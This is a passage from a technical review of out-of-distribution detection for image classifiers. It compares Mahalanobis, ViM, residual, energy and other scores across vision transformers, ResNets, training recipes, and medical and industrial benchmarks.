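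An average over classes can also hide severe failures. The pretrained transformer with the Mahalanobis score had the lowest average FPR95 in the study, but it accepted 98% of the images of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seals can be recognised, since a transformer trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K identified 92% of them correctly.

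### Failures on blank images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested the detectors on 17 sets of plain-colour and noise images, which they call unit tests, with the same 10% limit on FPR95 as in the Mahalanobis++ tests. They report these results separately because a camera fault or a covered lens could produce a blank image, and averaging would hide a detector's failure on such images.

ViM, the Mahalanobis score and the relative Mahalanobis score each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, both ViM and the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image. On a pretrained ViT, ViM accepted all the white images and 46% of the grey ones, while the Mahalanobis score rejected them all.

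A score based on the cosine between the feature and the class means failed several tests on only seven networks. The cosine ignores the feature's length, so this result fits the explanation that short features cause these failures.

### Training recipes for vision transformers

In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) examined which parts of training cause these differences. They tested 296 published vision transformers with the same basic design. Of these, 222 had ordinary supervised training on ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K, with varied settings. The other 74 were CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

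For networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score gave the best results on NINCO, with an FPR95 below 30% for the best networks. The largest logit gave an FPR95 of about 45% to 60%. On the unit tests, however, the largest logit had an FPR95 close to zero for all of these networks, while the Mahalanobis score often failed.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, accounted for much of the difference in results. Müller and Hein compared networks with the same pretraining but different learning rates during fine-tuning. At a rate of 0.01, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of around 0% on the unit tests for most pretrained networks, but at 0.03 it never fell below 30%. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of failure, since some networks with accuracies above 84% failed while others with about 79% passed.

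Networks pretrained with stronger weight decay and fine-tuned with a low learning rate did well on both NINCO and the unit tests. Müller and Hein suggest that weight decay gives the features a useful structure and that a low learning rate preserves it, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

Fine-tuning was still necessary. Before fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO for the best pretrained networks, and 40% to 90% on the unit tests.

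The results for CLIP are less consistent. In this study, feature-based scores on CLIP-pretrained networks, including ViM and the Mahalanobis score, commonly had an FPR95 above 90%. In the original NINCO study, ViM had an FPR95 of 51.7% and 56.9% on two CLIP-pretrained networks, 8 to 10 points lower than softmax. Both studies fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-1K, but they used different networks and image sizes. Knowing that a network was pretrained with CLIP is therefore not enough to predict whether a residual score will work.

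### One architecture, 56 recipes

Training can change the ranking even without pretraining on other data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), by the same group as PRISM, applies 21 post-hoc detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet-1K with a different strategy. Because the architecture and ID data stay fixed, differences between the versions come from the training strategy.

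No detector was best for all 56 versions. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy from the adversarially trained networks, the least accurate, to those trained with the original ResNet-50 recipe. It then fell slightly for recipes that increased accuracy through strong regularisation, such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Improving a classifier with these methods could therefore make its OOD detector worse.

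This may help explain some large disagreements between papers. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, Krumpl and colleagues report an average AUROC of 41.68% for energy and 89.83% for the Mahalanobis score. Yang and colleagues, who introduced CORE, report the reverse order, with 82.0% for energy and 63.6% for Mahalanobis. The two groups also used different OOD sets, and Yang and colleagues estimated the Mahalanobis score from only 1% of the training images, so the shared architecture does not make their results directly comparable.

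### Convolutional networks and transformers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier examined which scores perform best on which networks, and whether the geometry of the features can predict this. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. Half of the scores were computed from the logits or probabilities, and half mainly from the features.

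The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. The OOD sets included house numbers, scenes and textures. They were sorted into near, middle and far groups by their distance from each ID dataset in CLIP's feature space, rather than by eye. House numbers are in the middle group for the CIFAR datasets but the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

One of their two measures, AUGRC, is closely related to AUROC. It averages, over all acceptance rates, the share of inputs that the system accepts although they are errors. In the OOD tests, the errors are the OOD inputs, because misclassified ID images are left out. If a share *q* of the inputs is OOD, then

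$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{q^2}{2} + q(1-q)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

For a fixed mix of ID and OOD images, AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC. With equal numbers of each, an AUROC of 90% gives an AUGRC of 0.15, and chance gives 0.25.

Small differences between scores can be due to chance, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier look for groups of top scores. They rank the 22 scores in each test, average the ranks, and check every pair for a statistically significant difference. A top group contains the score with the best average rank and others that do not differ significantly from it or from each other. The table lists scores that often appeared in these groups.

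| Distance of OOD data | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | PCA error, ViM, Mahalanobis++, NNGuide, largest logit, pNML |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error, for three of the four ID datasets |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM, pNML |

CTM measures the angle between a feature and the typical feature of each class, and fDBD measures the feature's distance to the boundaries between classes. pNML estimates how much refitting the last layer to the test input could change the prediction.

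Residual and reconstruction scores were among the best at every distance on the transformer, but mostly not on VGG-13. With Deep Gamblers, one of the three training methods, the residual and Mahalanobis scores did reach some of the top groups for far data on VGG-13. NECO, which is closely related to the length-normalised residual, was also in the top groups fairly often on VGG-13, so differences in feature length may explain some of the plain residual's weakness there.

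The tests behind the table don't adjust for the 231 pairs of scores. An adjustment could add scores to the groups but wouldn't remove any, so appearing in a group is stronger evidence than being left out. On VGG-13, each score could use the version of the network, with or without dropout, that worked best for it on ID validation data, so some of the scores in a comparison come from different trained networks.

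The way OOD sets are grouped also affects which scores come first. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and the OOD sets divided into near and far groups, eight scores tied for first on the far group for the transformer. When a middle group was split off, kernel PCA won on the middle group, and the residual and ViM won on the far group. Averaging over the groups would hide both results.

### Can collapse predict the best score?

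Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use neural collapse to explain the difference between the networks. One of their eight measures of collapse is the mismatch between class means and classifier weights, which is zero when they align perfectly. This mismatch averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 on VGG-13, depending on the ID dataset, and between 0.85 and 1.27 on the transformer. Comparing features with the class means works well when the features gather tightly around those means and the means match the weights. Otherwise, more information remains in other directions that reconstruction scores can capture.

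The explanation is plausible, but the transformer started from pretrained weights and VGG-13 did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining. The NINCO results show that pretraining alone can greatly change how well a residual score performs.

Within each kind of network, pairs of trained networks that differed more in their collapse measures also tended to differ more in their rankings of the scores. The correlation between these differences was 0.70 for the transformers and between 0.37 and 0.63 for the three ways of training VGG-13. The ID dataset may explain part of this correlation, because it affects both collapse and rankings. With the dataset and classification performance controlled for, the correlation remained significant in three of the four cases.

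A correlation is useful in practice only if it helps to choose a score for a new network. A simple statistical model was trained on VGG-13 to predict, from the collapse measures alone, which scores would be in a top group, and was then applied to ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The model produced a shortlist of about eight scores for each network. Each shortlist was graded by the difference in AUGRC between its best score and the best of all 22.

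| Choice | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always CTM | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Shortlist predicted from collapse | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist cut the loss by 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM, the strongest fixed choice. But a random shortlist gave more than half of that improvement, because the evaluation counts only the best of eight scores, chosen after the results are known. Someone deploying a detector can't choose the best score this way without OOD data. The predicted shortlist also did better than random shortlists, which is the fairer comparison.

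Collapse measures didn't help with other families of networks. On fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet networks, the shortlists predicted from these measures did about as well as random ones. On classifiers built on self-supervised features, the prediction failed for far-OOD data. Collapse measures can therefore narrow the choice of score for closely related convolutional networks, but so far they don't help in deciding whether to use a residual with a transformer.

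### Using the predicted class's subspace

The same study tested changing the features before scoring, a step that can be combined with any score. The method fits a PCA subspace to each class's training features, then replaces a test feature with its projection onto the subspace of the class the network predicts. When the score is PCA reconstruction error, this amounts to measuring the residual from that class's subspace.

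This change improved PCA reconstruction error in all 32 comparisons on VGG-13 and in 26 of 32 on the transformer. It also improved GradNorm, a gradient-based score, in 25 of 32 on the transformer. On VGG-13 it made CTM significantly worse, while projection onto a single subspace shared by all classes helped CTM, fDBD and NNGuide.

The gains did not always produce a leading detector. On the transformer, PCA reconstruction error went from being in one top group to being in three. On VGG-13, projection onto the shared subspace improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, but the score was still not in any top group.

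### Medical and industrial images

Most detectors were developed on everyday photographs, but two newer benchmarks test them on other kinds of images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) covers tissue slides, endoscopy video and brain scans. *ICONIC-444* (2026) contains 3.1 million images from a controlled industrial setting, where the classes have clear boundaries and ID objects can't end up in the OOD sets the way they did in Places.

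Krumpl and colleagues ran the same detectors on both benchmarks and on OpenOOD when they tested PRISM. The table gives AUROC averaged over near, far and very dissimilar OOD images. ICONIC-444 has four tasks, and the last column averages the three on almonds, wheat and kernels. All these scores use only the last layers of the network.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | Tissue | Endoscopy | Brain scans | Food-grade | Other industrial |
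|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.01% | 41.68% | 66.54% | 32.94% | 65.83% | 94.09% | 58.32% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.87% | 85.64% | 76.17% | 51.12% | 99.28% | 89.87% | 93.34% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.83% | 89.83% | 78.14% | 73.66% | 98.73% | 88.96% | 97.43% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 80.53% | 89.88% | 80.72% | 71.69% | 99.88% | 90.54% | 97.98% |
| Residual | 52.10% | 84.23% | 80.93% | 76.44% | 98.84% | 54.68% | 96.76% |
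| ViM | 78.38% | 85.54% | 79.12% | 64.46% | 99.48% | 84.68% | 97.83% |

The plain residual was the best of these six scores on tissue and endoscopy but close to chance on CIFAR-100 and the food-grade task. ViM, which adds energy to the residual, scored between the two on both endoscopy and the food-grade task. On endoscopy, energy was well below chance and lowered ViM to 12 points below the residual. On the food-grade task, the residual was the weaker component, and ViM scored 9 points below energy.

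Mahalanobis++ was the most consistent of the six and beat ViM in every column. Results still depended on the network. Across all of ICONIC-444, the plain residual averaged 86.24% with a ResNet-18 and 93.54% with a ConvNeXt. ViM scored 8 points higher than the plain residual with the ResNet-18 and slightly lower with the ConvNeXt.

Other medical results seem to conflict with how poorly energy and softmax do in this table. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study of medical images in which no score beat the maximum softmax probability across all sources of failure. Those sources include misclassified familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones, and in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's own tests, scores based on probabilities were best at detecting misclassifications. The best detector of OOD images can therefore be worse than another score at detecting errors in general.

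### Layers and tuning

The layers that hold the useful information also differ between domains. Lee and colleagues' original multi-layer Mahalanobis detector combines distances from several layers, with weights learned from example OOD data. It averaged 98.41% on the three medical tasks but only 54.41% on ImageNet-1K.

Krumpl and colleagues fitted layer weights separately to different OOD sets. The weights favoured early layers for tissue slides, middle layers for endoscopy and late layers for ImageNet-1K. They differed even between SSB-hard and NINCO, which are both near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. A detector tuned on one kind of OOD image can therefore work poorly on another.

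This also suggests why detectors that use only the last layer did worse on medical images. A change of scanner or surgical instrument can alter colour and texture, which early layers represent directly and late layers may discard. Replacing last-layer features with features joined from several layers raised a residual score's average AUROC on the medical tasks from 85.40% to 95.72%. On ImageNet-1K, where the late layers were more useful, the same change lowered it from 84.23% to 76.39%.
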